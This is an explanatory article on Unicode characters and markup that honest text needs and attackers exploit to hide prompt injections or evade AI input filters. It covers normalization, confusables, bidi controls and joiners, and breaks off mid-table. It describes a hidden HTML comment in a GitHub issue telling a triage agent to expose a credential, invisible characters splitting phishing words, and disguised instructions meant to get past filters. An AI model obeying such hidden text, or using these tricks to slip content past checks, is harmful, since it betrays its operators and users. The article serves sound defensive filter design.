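# Characters and markup that honest content needs and attackers abuse in AI input filters

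## What an input filter does and why some characters cannot simply be banned

The Welsh flag emoji set off a filter that Microsoft researchers had written to find instructions to AI models hidden in email. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, encodes that flag partly with invisible characters, and the first version of the filter caught every message that contained one of them.

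An input filter is any step that inspects or changes text before an AI model reads it. It is usually meant to stop prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make it follow instructions that its operator or user did not give. A job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV that tells a screening model to rank the applicant first. Attackers favour characters and formats that readers cannot see or that programs handle inconsistently, but honest writers need many of the same ones. Persian spelling needs an invisible character, and email needs an unreadable encoding called base64. A dual-use token is a character, sequence, piece of markup or encoding that honest content needs and an attacker can exploit. A filter can apply a blanket ban, which removes or refuses the token wherever it appears, or a context rule, which allows the token only in positions, fields or sequences where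 honest content uses it. Microsoft's researchers moved from a blanket ban to a context rule when they exempted the flags.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks prompt injection first among the main security risks in applications built on language models. It would not have made the top ten if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare. OWASP also advises developers to assume that some injection will get through and to limit what the model can do when it does. Under that advice, a filter is one of several layers of defense and does not have to catch every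 attack regardless of how much honest text it blocks.

### From bytes to the model

Suppose a café owner in Cardiff emails a supplier who uses an AI assistant to read incoming mail. The message contains the word "café" and ends with a Welsh flag emoji.

The supplier's computer receives bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Software decodes them into code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters. Code points are written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits, so the Latin letter a is U+0061. The number of code points can differ from the number of characters a reader sees on the screen. The é may arrive as one code point, U+00E9, or as two, a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0301. The flag is one picture but seven code points, which take 28 bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web.

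The next step is normalization, which converts different encodings of the same text to one standard form. A search for "café" then finds the word whether its é is stored as one character or as an e plus an accent. The form called NFC joins the e and its accent and otherwise changes very little. NFKC also replaces stylistic variants with plain characters, so wide letters from East Asian typesetting become ordinary letters and superscript digits become normal digits. This helps a filter catch a forbidden word written in wide letters, but it also turns 2⁵ into 25. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), the Unicode Consortium's reference document on the subject, warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares the operation to changing capitals into small letters, which helps when checking whether two strings are equivalent but may do damage as a permanent edit.

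Neither NFC nor NFKC removes invisible characters in general. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied watermarks made from look-alike and invisible characters in 40 language varieties, and lists NFC as erasing almost nothing and NFKC as erasing only the stylistic variants. Security advice often uses "normalize" more loosely. Microsoft tells defenders to "normalize before you match", by which it means they should also strip or fold invisible code points. An engineer who follows that advice by calling a standard NFKC function will leave in place the tag characters, the invisible code points inside the Welsh flag emoji.

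The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalized strings can produce one that is not normalized, because the second can begin with an accent that belongs on the last letter of the first. If software normalizes a user's question and a retrieved document separately and then joins them into a prompt, the prompt may not be normalized.

The filter's rules then run over the text. They may look for phrases, for ranges of code points or for patterns of markup, and some filters add a trained classifier. When a rule matches, the filter can respond in five ways:

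- delete the token and pass on the rest;
- replace it with something harmless, such as a space or a visible marker;
- reject the whole message;
- flag the message for a person or a stricter check and leave its text alone;
- decode the token and inspect what it contains.

The choice matters to honest senders, since deleting the tag characters, for one, turns the Welsh flag into a plain black one.

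The tokenizer comes last. It cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and gives each piece a number. The model looks up a list of values for each number and computes with those. In an example from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), one tokenizer may hold "dogs" as a single piece, and another may split it into "dog" and "s". Many tokenizers first split or rewrite the text by fixed rules, a step that *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes as often overlooked. Developers make all these decisions before they train the model, and *MoTo* (2026) counts them among the least revisited in the whole process.

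Tokenizers mostly do not clean up what the filter misses. Of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, ten apply no Unicode normalization and twelve keep zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Eleven can fall back on raw bytes, so even a character absent from the training text reaches the model in some form. The tokenizers date from 2019 (mBERT) to 2025, and those of the newest commercial models may differ.

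Cleaning input can remove characters that honest content needs. The tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM, which do normalize or remove zero-width characters, also reduce tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space, and program code often depends on that whitespace. The tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, cannot represent curly braces. Google presumably didn't intend to ban them, but the effect is the same as a blanket ban, and it makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages.

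### What a person sees and what the model reads

Display software turns the same code points into an image by picking fonts, working out the direction of each script and interpreting markup. The text a person sees in that image may differ from the text encoded in the token numbers the model receives.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) describe a case from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code and where AI agents now sort incoming reports. In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with one of Google's projects. The raw text also contained an HTML comment, which GitHub never displays, so a maintainer reading the page would have seen only the complaint about the bug. The hidden comment contained instructions for the project's sorting agent to expose an access credential.

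Displayed text can also differ from the underlying text when no passage is hidden. A Cyrillic а and a Latin a look identical in most fonts but have different code points. Examples in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) show that invisible direction marks can make a line of program code appear to do the reverse of what it does. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) documents PDF files whose extracted text differs from the page on the screen.

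A gap does not prove bad intent either. Nemecek and colleagues recount a case from April 2025, when the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI models were leaving narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in long answers. These look like ordinary spaces and survive pasting into a document. Some people took them for a secret watermark, but OpenAI called them a side effect of training. Anyone who pasted such an answer into another AI system would have unknowingly sent it unusual characters.

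Attackers use the gap either to hide text from people while the model reads it, as in the GitHub report, or to break up words so that a filter misses them while people can still read them. Microsoft found the second use while looking for the first. Its improved filter matched about 21,000 emails on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Almost all the new matches were phishing messages about business loans, with no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible character, a tag space, inside words such as "funding". Recipients still saw the word, but a search for "funding" would fail, and a classifier's tokenizer might split it into "fun", one or more unusual tokens, and "ding". The trick may have achieved little, because Microsoft says other checks, such as the sender's reputation, flagged over 99 percent of the messages anyway.

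Attackers can use tag characters to hide a message or to split words so that a filter's rules miss them, and a defence against one use can be useless against the other. When the characters hide a message, a filter can decode it and judge its content, and deleting it leaves a harmless email. In the loan emails that Microsoft's researchers examined, the tag characters split words and would have decoded to a space. The filter has to delete them to rejoin the words before it looks for anything. The scam is still in the email after the deletion, but the rules can now match it.

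Nakibly and Babo found several attackers who disguised the wording of text that was already invisible to people. One made the same request twice, altering characters the second time to get past filters. Disguised words in invisible text need to be legible only to the model.

### Lists, false positives and base rates

An input filter can use a blocklist, which blocks listed input and allows everything else, or an allowlist, which allows only listed input. For example, a username field with an allowlist might accept only the letters a to z and digits. Blocklists seem like the natural way to stop prompt injection, since attacks tend to reuse phrases.

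Nakibly and Babo assembled a list of 3,721 typical attack phrases and searched a month of GitHub discussions for them. After they set aside the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' own owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of these were false positives, meaning honest content that a filter blocks, alters or flags. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software that detects injections. GitHub is an unusually hard place to use such a list because so many of its users discuss security. The share of false positives might be lower on a hotel's booking page, but ordinary English would still match some of the phrases.

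The harm from a false positive rate depends on the base rate of attacks, which is how often they occur in ordinary traffic before filtering. The same two researchers examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments on GitHub. About 4.9 million of them, or 3.4 percent, contained hidden text, not counting routine markers left by bots. Forty-three contained a hidden attack on someone else's agent. That is one attack per 3.3 million items, or per roughly 114,000 items with hidden text. A filter that caught all 43 and wrongly flagged one honest item in 10,000 would raise about 330 false alarms per attack. The count excludes attacks in plain view, so the base rate of all injection on GitHub is higher by an unknown amount.

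How strongly a dual-use token suggests an attack depends on the token and where it appears. Of the two million most popular projects on GitHub, 1,777 had invisible Unicode characters in the README, the file that introduces a project. Nearly all were legitimate, and Nakibly and Babo found only one that gave instructions to an AI agent reading the file. In email, Microsoft found tag characters so rare outside flag emoji that their presence is a strong warning sign. Treating the invisible non-joiner the same way would mark correctly spelled Persian as suspicious.

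### Identifiers and running text

Much of the published guidance on dangerous characters concerns identifiers. An identifier is a string that refers to one particular thing, such as a username, a domain name or a variable name in a program. An identifier only works if people can tell it apart from others. If two domain names look the same, a bank's customer may type a password into the wrong website.

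For this purpose the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) divides all characters into Allowed and Restricted. A system starts from the set C of characters that its own syntax supports and narrows it to

C′ = (C ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exception

The filter keeps characters that are both supported and Allowed, then adds back the exceptions its system needs, such as a dollar sign in a programming language. The Allowed set already includes some characters needed for spelling, such as the raised dot of Catalan, which is neither a letter nor a digit.

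The Unicode Consortium explains that keeping characters out of identifiers "does not affect the general use of those characters" in documents. This is true only as long as the rule is applied just to identifiers. AI models mostly receive running text, such as emails, articles, chat messages and program files. A developer who used the Restricted list as a prompt filter would ban superscripts and both of the invisible joiners. Read literally, the list would also ban the space between words, because a space cannot be part of an identifier.

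Banning a character also does more harm in ordinary text than in usernames. Someone whose preferred username is refused can pick another, but a Persian writer has no other correct way to write "a letter", which becomes "names of" without its invisible non-joiner. Even for identifiers, the Unicode Consortium warns that excluding the joiners entirely makes common words in some languages impossible to write properly. Similarly, mixing Latin and Cyrillic letters is suspicious within a domain name but normal in a Russian sentence that mentions an American company.

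The two kinds of text often appear in the same message. For program code, the Unicode Consortium recommends that a programming language treat differently encoded versions of the same variable name as one name, but never silently normalize the quoted text nearby. An email to an AI assistant similarly mixes links and addresses with prose. A filter can apply the strict rules to a link and leave the surrounding sentence alone, provided it correctly identifies where the link begins and ends.

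## Letters that look alike across alphabets

The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic alphabets share shapes such as A, O and T because the Romans took their letters from Greek by way of the Etruscans, and scholars in medieval Bulgaria based Cyrillic largely on Greek capitals. Unicode encodes each script's letters separately because they behave differently. For example, the Latin capital B, the Greek beta and the Cyrillic ve look the same, but their lowercase forms are b, β and в. Characters or strings that look alike but have different code points are called confusables, and single look-alike characters are also called homoglyphs.

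An attacker can use lookalike letters from another alphabet to register a domain name that resembles a bank's, or to spell a phrase that people can still read but a filter's search misses. Normalizing the text with NFC or NFKC does not prevent either trick. Both leave a Cyrillic а unchanged because Unicode defines it as a different letter from the Latin a, not as another encoding of it.

Banning all non-Latin letters would stop both tricks, but it would also block everyone who writes in Russian, Greek, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. Banning only the look-alikes is hardly better, because some ordinary words consist entirely of them, such as сахар, the Russian word for sugar. A filter that deleted the look-alikes would delete the whole word, and one that replaced them with the matching Latin letters would produce "caxap", which is not a word in Russian or English.

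### How the skeleton algorithm works

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, or UTS 39) contains a method for testing whether two strings are confusable. Software converts each string into a "skeleton", and the strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. The current version of the standard, 18.0, dates from August 2026.

The method relies on a data file, confusables.txt, which assigns many characters a prototype. A prototype is a character or short sequence that stands for everything with the same shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic а is the Latin a, and the prototype of œ is an o followed by an e. A character with no entry in the file is its own prototype. The algorithm has four steps:

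1. Convert the string to NFD, a normalization form that splits accented letters into a letter and an accent.
2. Remove "default ignorable" characters, which are mostly invisible. They include the joiners and the tag characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, because the replacements may need splitting or reordering.

The Unicode Consortium gives "paypal" as an example, with an impostor that has Cyrillic letters in place of both a's. The code points change as follows:

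| Step | Genuine name | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C | 0070 0430 0079 0070 0430 006C |
| 1. Decompose | no change | no change |
| 2. Drop ignorable characters | no change | no change |
| 3. Map to prototypes | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C |
| 4. Decompose again | no change | no change |

The third step turns each 0430 into 0061, so the two skeletons match. The second step would have removed an invisible joiner if someone had also put one between the letters. For strings with Hebrew or Arabic letters, the full algorithm first arranges the characters in the order a screen displays them.

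Because every character has one prototype, if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X also matches Z, even if nobody would confuse X with Z. The dotted and dotless i, for instance, count as confusable because they look the same once both carry an accent. The Consortium accepts some excess matches like these because measuring degrees of similarity would need much more computation and better data. Resemblance also depends on the font and the reader, so the data file can only approximate it.

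### Why a skeleton should not replace the text

The Consortium warns developers not to use skeletons to normalize text. The capital I and the digit 1 both have the small letter l as their prototype, so the skeleton of "Invoice 11" is "lnvoice ll". The second step also removes the joiners that Persian spelling needs. A filter can avoid this damage by computing the skeleton from a copy and passing the original text to the model. If it stores skeletons, it has to recompute them when it moves to a new version of Unicode, because the prototypes can change.

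NFKC also replaces characters, but it goes by meaning, whereas confusables.txt goes by shape. A developer who writes as paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, compared the two in the data for Unicode 16.0. One conflict concerns the long s (ſ) of old printing. NFKC turns it into s, but its prototype is f. The other 30 are styled versions of three characters:

| Characters | Number | Prototype, in lower case | NFKC result, in lower case |
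|---|---|---|---|
| Long s | 1 | f | s |
| Styled capital I | 16 | l | i |
| Styled digit 0 | 7 | o | 0 |
| Styled digit 1 | 7 | l | 1 |

The effect depends on how a developer uses the data. paultendo recommends running NFKC first, then rejecting any remaining character that resembles a Latin letter. In that system the 31 entries have no effect, because NFKC has already replaced those characters. A system that skips NFKC would wrongly flag "teſt" as containing an imitation f, and one that rewrites text using the confusables data would turn it into "teft".

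Fewer of these conflicts affect full skeletons. A bold digit 1 becomes l whether or not NFKC runs first, because the plain digit 1 has the same prototype. The styled capital I also becomes l, unless the software converts it to lower case first. The long s, however, gives a different skeleton depending on whether NFKC runs first. paultendo reported the conflicts to the Consortium as a gap in its documentation, since UTS 39 does not explain how to combine the two operations.

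### Script sets and restriction levels

Skeletons show that two strings look alike, but not whether either one mixes alphabets. For that, UTS 39 assigns each character c a set S(c) of the scripts it belongs to. The resolved script set of a string X is the intersection of these sets over all its characters:

R(X) = ⋂ S(c), for every c in X

A string is mixed-script if R(X) is empty and single-script otherwise. Digits and most punctuation belong to every script, so they never make R(X) empty. Chinese characters and the two Japanese syllabaries share an additional "Japanese" label, so ordinary Japanese counts as single-script although it combines three sets of characters.

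Confusable pairs then fall into classes:

- Single-script confusables have at least one script in common. The Croatian word "ljeto" (summer) can begin with the letters l and j or with a single character that looks like both.
- Mixed-script confusables have no script in common, like the two versions of "paypal".
- Whole-script confusables are mixed-script confusables in which each string is single-script. The English word "scope" has a twin written entirely in Cyrillic letters.

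A check for mixed scripts catches the false "paypal" but not the Cyrillic "scope", which mixes nothing.

UTS 39 also defines six restriction levels for identifiers. Each level accepts everything the stricter ones do.

| Level | What it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | Unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation | cafe |
| 2. Single Script | Any one script | café, сахар |
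| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin combined with Chinese, Japanese or Korean | Tシャツ (Japanese for "T-shirt") |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin combined with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek | a name in Latin and Thai letters |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us |
| 6. Unrestricted | Characters that the identifier rules exclude | x² |

Mixing Cyrillic or Greek with Latin isn't allowed until level 5 because they share so many letter shapes with Latin. A Thai letter in an English word, by contrast, is easy to see.

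The Unicode Consortium warns that flagging every string that has a look-alike in another script would catch a large number of legitimate strings, because the data contain so many Latin and Cyrillic look-alike pairs. The test would flag the English word "scope", for example, because someone could write a look-alike in Cyrillic letters.

The Consortium suggests checking the surrounding text. The word "circle" also has a Cyrillic lookalike. Either version is unremarkable when the domain ending is in the same script, but a browser might warn the user when the Cyrillic version comes before .com or the Latin version comes before .рф, the Cyrillic ending for Russian domains. A mismatch is only a clue, since honest domain names sometimes use one script before the dot and another after it.

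### How browsers display international domain names

Browsers have applied rules of this kind for years. The domain name system handles a name with non-English characters in an ASCII form called Punycode, which begins with "xn--". For example, öbb.at becomes xn--bb-eka.at. A browser can display either form, and the link works either way. Displaying Punycode exposes an impostor but makes an honest name unreadable.

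Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* sets out the rules in Google's browser, which is built on the Chromium project's code. Chrome checks each part of the name between dots separately. Among other things, it displays Punycode if a part:

- contains a character outside the Consortium's Allowed set;
- mixes Latin, Cyrillic and Greek letters, or mixes number systems;
- consists entirely of Cyrillic letters that look Latin, unless the domain ending is Cyrillic or, like .ru, is home to many Cyrillic names;
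- has the same skeleton as a popular domain after Chrome removes the accents.

Chrome can also block the page with a warning when a name's skeleton matches that of a top 500 site or one the user has recently visited. The user can dismiss the warning, and Chrome doesn't show it for sites the user visits often.

Chrome's rule for all-Cyrillic names took two attempts. The Google engineer jungshik switched off a general test for whole-script confusables in *Implement a new IDN display policy*, a code review opened in 2015. The test would have blocked the German "bücher" (books), the Swedish "färgbolaget" and the ending .рф. But without such a test, Chrome displayed an all-Cyrillic imitation of apple.com as if it were the real address. The researcher Xudong Zheng publicized the imitation in 2017 and had obtained a valid security certificate for it, according to Punycoder's *IDN homograph attack*.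 Chrome's replacement test, in Chromium's *Block domain labels made of Cyrillic letters that look alike Latin*, applied only to Cyrillic look-alikes under endings such as .com and .uk.

Mozilla's Firefox developers considered the same rule and rejected it. In the discussion under Mozilla's *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, Gervase Markham argued that the rule would make Cyrillic a second-class script, because a Russian business would lose a readable .com address if its name happened to resemble Latin letters, while an English business would face no such limit. Markham wanted the registries that sell domain names to refuse imitations. Daniel Veditz, also of Mozilla, pointed out that registries don't control subdomains, the parts that an owner adds in front of a registered name.

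Markham also doubted that anyone had lost anything of value to a whole-script imitation. Punycoder cites a later study by the internet company Akamai, which found 6,670 active look-alike domains in 32 days of traffic in 2022 and 29,071 devices that had contacted at least one. These figures don't measure how many of the domains were whole-script imitations or how many visitors were harmed.

### What the error figures show

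Under the policy that jungshik proposed in 2015, Chrome would show Punycode for about 0.2 percent of roughly one million international .com names, 48 of 200,000 names under .xyz, and 3 of 25,000 under .jp. Most of the affected .com names contained characters outside the permitted set. jungshik's *Add checks against spoofing attempt at top domains* reports that the number of affected .com names rose from 3,018 to 4,571 after Chrome added the comparison with popular domains in May 2017.

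Nobody sorted the names into honest and hostile ones, so these figures are not false positive rates. The Mozilla developers had the same problem with an estimate that the Cyrillic rule would affect 2,800 .com names. Veditz asked how many of those were legitimate, but nobody in the discussion answered.

*Funny Accents*, by Le Pochat, Van Goethem and Joosen, cites a 2018 count by Liu and colleagues that found 1,516 imitations of top 1,000 sites among 1.4 million registered international names, or about one in 920. Chrome was displaying Punycode for about one in 220 .com names. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different names and years, and an impostor can imitate a less popular site. But it suggests that many of the names Chrome displayed as Punycode were not imitating a major site.

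Le Pochat and colleagues also measured honest demand for accented domain names. From the page titles of popular websites, they derived 15,276 names that the owners might want, such as nestlé.com for the company at nestle.com. Registry rules barred 9 percent of them. Few registries accept the letter Š, which put brands such as the carmaker Škoda at a disadvantage. Of the 3,189 registered names, at least half appeared to belong to the owner of the original domain and about a third to someone else, mostly speculators. None appeared on the four main blacklists that the researchers checked, although blacklists miss many phishing sites. Under its rule, Chrome would show nestlé.com as Punycode if nestle.com were on the list of popular domains, no matter who owned the accented name.

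Browsers also missed many imitations. In *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) ran more than 9,000 test cases on browser versions from 2015 to 2020 and found weaknesses in every browser. In a user study, they found that the names that got through were still highly deceptive. According to Punycoder's report of their results for 1,855 registered look-alike domains, Chrome showed Punycode for 64.1 percent, Safari for 9.7 percent and Firefox for 6.1 percent. Chrome's stricter rules probably explain much of the difference. Those versions are now old, so the percentages may have changed. Hu and colleagues also found that Chrome had at times relaxed its rules, which Punycoder attributes to a wish to spare legitimate names.

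### Applying the rules to running text

The browsers' rules work better on the links in a message than on its sentences. When Chromium tightened Chrome's rule on mixed scripts in October 2017, the change affected almost no honest domain names, because the major registries already refused most mixtures of Latin with other scripts. Nobody screens emails and articles for such mixtures before they reach a filter.

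Spaces and foreign names would make many honest emails fail the restriction-level test, so a filter would have to check each word separately. A Russian sentence that mentions Microsoft would then pass, because no single word in it mixes scripts. But some legitimate words and expressions do mix them. Biologists write TNFα for a protein, engineers write kΩ for a thousand ohms, and the formula for a circle's circumference contains 2πr. Russian writers sometimes add a Cyrillic case ending directly to a foreign brand name. Level 3 would accept the Japanese word for "T-shirt", but it would reject all of these because it forbids mixing Latin with Greek or Cyrillic.

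Normalization can create further false positives. The "µ" in "5 µm" is usually the micro sign, U+00B5, which Unicode treats as common to all scripts, so the unit counts as single-script. NFKC replaces the sign with the Greek letter mu, U+03BC, which makes "μm" a mixture of Greek and Latin. A filter that runs NFKC before its script check would flag a measurement that it would otherwise have passed.

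The Unicode Consortium's advice on email addresses already sets different rules for different fields. The part before the @ must be in NFKC form, not mix number systems, and meet whatever restriction level the administrator has chosen. The display name, such as "Joey", only has to be in NFC form and avoid certain direction controls and long stacks of accents. It may mix scripts and include emoji. The text of a message is more like the display name than the address, because people read it and computers don't use it to find a mailbox.

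Skeletons are more useful than script checks for prose, provided that the filter has something to compare them with. A filter searching for "new instructions" can lowercase the phrase and a copy of the incoming text, compute both skeletons, and check whether the text's skeleton contains the phrase's. If it does, but the original text doesn't contain the phrase, something has altered the spelling. A Russian email about sugar would pass because сахар does not resemble any phrase on the filter's list, and so would text containing TNFα or "5 µm". Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In jungshik's test, Chrome's skeleton comparison with popular domains added about two microseconds per name, although an email is much longer than a domain name.

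A phrase that matches only as a skeleton is better evidence of an attack than a plain match, which was usually a false positive in Nakibly and Babo's GitHub search. An honest writer has little reason to spell "instructions" with a Cyrillic с, but it can happen by accident. The letter shares a key with the Latin c on the standard Russian keyboard, so someone who switches layouts too late can leave one in an English word. Web pages also put invisible soft hyphens in long words to show where a line may break, and the skeleton algorithm removes them. A filter that rejected every skeleton-only match would therefore block some typing errors and ordinary web pages. It could instead send the unchanged message to a stricter check.

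## Invisible controls for text direction and letter joining

The skeleton algorithm can safely discard invisible characters because it works on a copy of the text, but many filters delete the same characters from the text they pass to the model. These characters include the bidi controls, which set the display order of text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts, and the joiners, which control whether neighbouring characters connect. Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and several South Asian languages need one group or both.

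### What right-to-left text needs

Computers store text in the order people read it. The first letter of a Hebrew word comes first in memory, and display software places it on the right. Numbers and English names run from left to right even in Hebrew and Arabic text, so a sentence that mentions a price or a foreign company runs in both directions.

The Unicode Consortium (2026) publishes the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, which software uses to work out the display order of text. Letters have a fixed direction, but spaces and most punctuation take theirs from the characters around them. Most sentences display correctly under these rules without any invisible characters.

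Automatic ordering of mixed left-to-right and right-to-left text can fail where the two directions meet. If a Hebrew sentence mentions the programming language C++, the plus signs stand between a Latin letter and a Hebrew one, so they follow the paragraph's direction and the reader sees "++C". Typing a left-to-right mark after the second plus sign fixes this. The mark behaves like an invisible Latin letter, which keeps the plus signs to the right of the C.

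The wrong paragraph direction can also reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Unicode Technical Standard 55, or UTS 55) contains an Arabic sentence that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", with both names in Latin letters. In a left-to-right paragraph, YouTube appears on the left and Google on the right, so an Arabic reader, starting from the right, reads that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. The Unicode Consortium corrects the display by putting a pair of invisible controls around the sentence.

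Unicode has twelve bidi controls:

| Group | Code points | Effect on display | Where the effect ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | Act like an invisible letter with a fixed direction | No closing character needed |
| Embeddings | U+202A, U+202B | Treat the following text as a passage in a given direction | U+202C |
| Overrides | U+202D, U+202E | Force all the following characters into one direction | U+202C |
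| Isolates | U+2066, U+2067, U+2068 | Treat the following text as a passage separate from its surroundings | U+2069 |

Embeddings, overrides and isolates are stateful, so each one changes a setting until a closing character restores it. If the closing character is missing, the change lasts until the end of the paragraph and can rearrange all the text up to that point. The Unicode Consortium warns that software can disturb large stretches of text by removing a closing character. A program that splits a long document into pieces for a model could do the same by accident if it cuts between an opening control and its closing character.

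Even a properly closed embedding can affect the order of the text around it. This made embeddings hard to use, so in Unicode 6.3 the Consortium added isolates, which cannot affect the order of surrounding text. It kept embeddings for older documents. Overrides have a few honest uses, such as in a part number that mixes English letters, Hebrew letters and digits, but the Consortium advises writers to avoid them wherever possible for security reasons.

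Web authors can set direction with HTML instead. The Consortium recommends that software converting a web page to plain text insert the equivalent controls to keep the text in the correct order. An AI assistant that reads web pages as plain text may therefore receive bidi controls that no person typed.

Bidi controls affect only the display. A model receives its tokens in stored order, so it reads the sentence about YouTube and Google correctly with or without them. A filter that deletes the controls may do no harm if the assistant only writes an English summary, but if the assistant quotes the Arabic sentence to a colleague, the colleague may read it backwards.

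### Trojan Source

An attacker can use the same controls to show a person something different from what a program reads. The Cambridge researchers Boucher and Anderson applied this to source code in *Trojan Source*, a paper released in November 2021 and published at a conference in 2023. They placed bidi controls in string literals, which are pieces of quoted text in a program, and in comments, which a compiler ignores when it translates the code into a form a computer can run. The controls rearranged the line on the screen, so a reviewer might see a working security check in text that the compiler treated as a comment. In their announcement on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compared the displayed code to an anagram and noted that projects such as operating systems depend on human reviewers to catch malicious contributions.

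Alpine Linux's *CVE-2021-42574* contains the public record of the vulnerability, which describes an issue in the Bidirectional Algorithm. The record also gives the Unicode Consortium's alternative view that the issue comes from the nature of international text and affects the applications that display it. The algorithm already lets applications adjust how they display program code. Debian's *CVE-2021-42574* lists an old package of the Rust compiler as vulnerable but rates the issue "unimportant".

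The researchers had warned the makers of compilers, editors and code-hosting sites in advance. The developers of the Rust programming language received the report on July 25, 2021, more than three months before publication. In that time they searched every package version published through October 17 on crates.io, Rust's public library of shared code. According to the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021), five packages contained the stateful controls, and none used them maliciously.

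Every match was therefore a false positive, but there were only five. The scan is weaker evidence about attacks, because attackers had little reason to use a technique that nobody had yet published.

Rust 1.56.1, released on the day of the disclosure, by default rejects code with these controls in a comment or string literal. The ban causes programmers little inconvenience, because one who needs a control in a string can write an escape sequence, a visible code that the compiler converts to the invisible character. Someone writing an email in Arabic can't do this, because no compiler will process the message before the recipient reads it.

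Even in code, escape sequences leave the programmer looking at text in the wrong order. In the source of the Arabic sentence, Google would seem to be a subsidiary of YouTube, although the finished program would display the sentence correctly. The Unicode Consortium therefore considers it more reliable to use the invisible characters themselves, with an editor that can reveal them.

Rust's list covers the nine stateful characters but not the three marks. On the day of the release, Wilk (2021) asked on a security mailing list whether the omission was intentional. The marks are less dangerous because their effect is local, and Rust accepts two of them wherever a space may appear. But in one UTS 55 example, marks around a Rust operator make code that shifts a number's bits left look like it shifts them right.

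GitHub (2025) warns readers about the characters instead of blocking them. Since May 2025 it has displayed a notice on files that contain hidden Unicode text, which GitHub says may be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI". In the notice, GitHub asks readers to open the file in an editor that reveals the characters and check that they are necessary. This places very little burden on honest authors, but it does not protect an AI agent that downloads the file without displaying the page.

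### Closing controls where they open

UTS 55 advises against prohibiting bidi controls, and one of its examples shows that a ban would not stop misleading code. A loop in the programming language Ada seems to go from the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet to the last, but it starts at the last letter and ends at the first, so its body never runs. The line contains no invisible characters. The two Hebrew letters appear in reverse order on the screen because Hebrew is written from right to left.

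The Unicode Consortium instead wants editors to follow the structure of the code. An editor divides each line into "atoms", such as a variable name or the contents of a comment. It then puts the atoms in a fixed order and applies the Bidirectional Algorithm separately inside each one. Hebrew text in a comment still reads from right to left, but it cannot change places with the code beside it. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code has mostly worked this way since version 1.66.

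Programmers also read code in emails and terminals, which display it as plain text without parsing its structure. For these cases, UTS 55 suggests a warning when the effect of a control extends from one atom into another. On their website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* (2023), Boucher and Anderson similarly recommend that programming languages forbid unclosed controls in comments and string literals.

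Both recommendations lead to a context rule under which a control must close within the line or literal where it opens. Software can apply the rule by keeping a list of open controls:

1. Start each line or literal with an empty list.
2. Add every embedding, override or isolate that opens.
3. At U+202C, remove the last entry if it is an embedding or an override.
4. At U+2069, remove the last open isolate and anything that opened inside it.
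5. At the end, report an error if the list still has entries.

A strict version would also report a closing character that has nothing to close. Such a character does nothing by itself, but it could close a control in the surrounding text if a program later inserts the literal into a longer sentence.

UTS 55 includes a procedure that repairs some of these errors. If a comment ends in the middle of a line, the procedure adds the missing closing characters. A comment that runs to the end of its line needs none, because the line break ends the control's effect. An unclosed control in a string literal produces an error message instead, since an extra character there would change the program's data.

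The Bidirectional Algorithm ends every control at the end of a paragraph, which is the closest equivalent in an email or web page to a line of code. An unclosed control matters more when software inserts text into a line with other text, such as a sender's name beside an address. The Unicode Consortium allows the three marks in email display names but no stateful controls, because those could rearrange characters outside the name. It also suggests that software put isolates around each part of the address when displaying it. An input filter could follow the same approach and check every name, title or search result before adding it to a prompt.

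The closing rule limits how much text a control affects, but not what the control does to that text. A properly closed override can make letters stored in reverse look like a normal word, which a person would read but a filter searching the stored text would miss. Overrides have so few honest uses that a filter could send any message containing one to a stricter check, while leaving properly closed embeddings and isolates alone.

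### Where joiners belong

Most letters in a Persian word connect to their neighbours. The zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) breaks a connection without adding a space, and Persian writers use it before many word endings. Writers use the zero-width joiner (ZWJ) to request a connected form. Deleting either character can change the spelling of a word, so it affects the model as well as human readers.

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS 39) sets three conditions for joiners in identifiers. The conditions depend on the characters on either side of the joiner, so software can apply them without identifying the language.

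| Condition | Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
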